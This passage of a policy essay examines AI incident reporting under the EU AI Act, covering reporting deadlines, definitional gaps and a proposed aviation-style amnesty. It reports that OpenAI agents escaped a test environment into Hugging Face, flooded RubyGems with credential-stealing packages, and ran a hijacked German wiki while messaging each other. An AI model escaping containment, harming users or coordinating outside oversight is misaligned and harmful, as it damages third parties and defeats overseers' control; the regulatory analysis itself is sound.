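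Test results also seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a limit. Anthropic, for example, tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it was uncertain whether its model had crossed one. A duty that applied only after a clear positive result would have started later, if at all. The rule therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. This is a narrower form of the original dispute, and it is easier to settle because both sides can see the test and the cost of the safeguard.

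### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns. The Commission also wants reports to be compatible with the OECD's common framework, a voluntary template from February 2025. The template has 29 items, such as what happened and who was harmed, and seven of them are compulsory. If authorities in different countries asked for the same items, researchers could combine their reports, but these would still omit incidents that companies didn't notice or admit.

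The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73. The article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026 to a category that will stay empty until December 2027. The guidance on Article 73 was still a draft in August 2026, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

Many existing systems, which have had the most time to cause harm, will stay outside the duty even after that. Under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates is covered only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An employer could keep using hiring software from 2026 for years, and the software's failures might never appear in the reports.

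Developers of the most capable models already have to report incidents under Article 55. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office, but American law didn't require it to report the incident to anyone, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

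Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, doubts that the EU's rules clearly required reporting either. The Act defines a serious incident by death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems before they added the rules on models, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. It is also unclear whether near misses count as serious incidents.

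OpenAI didn't report every incident. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. OpenAI did report that incident, but the Commission wouldn't say when it had done so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

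The wiki case also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They consider a catastrophe caused by a disobedient AI system the most speculative risk, partly because they expect that a system that misbehaved in a minor task would be shut down and redesigned immediately. The agents on the wiki carried on for two months. Nothing close to a catastrophe followed, but regulators can't count on developers to notice early failures quickly.

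The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, according to MLex (2026). But officials can ask precise questions only about incidents they already know about.

Herbosch suggests copying aviation, where people who report a safety problem can gain protection from penalties. The AI Office could promise more lenient treatment to companies that report everything, including near misses. A company might then report a serious failure mainly to escape punishment, so the protection shouldn't cover deliberate violations or excuse companies from compensating victims. Within those limits, the proposal makes sense, because a regulator can't use unreported near misses to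 decide whether a risk is still hypothetical.
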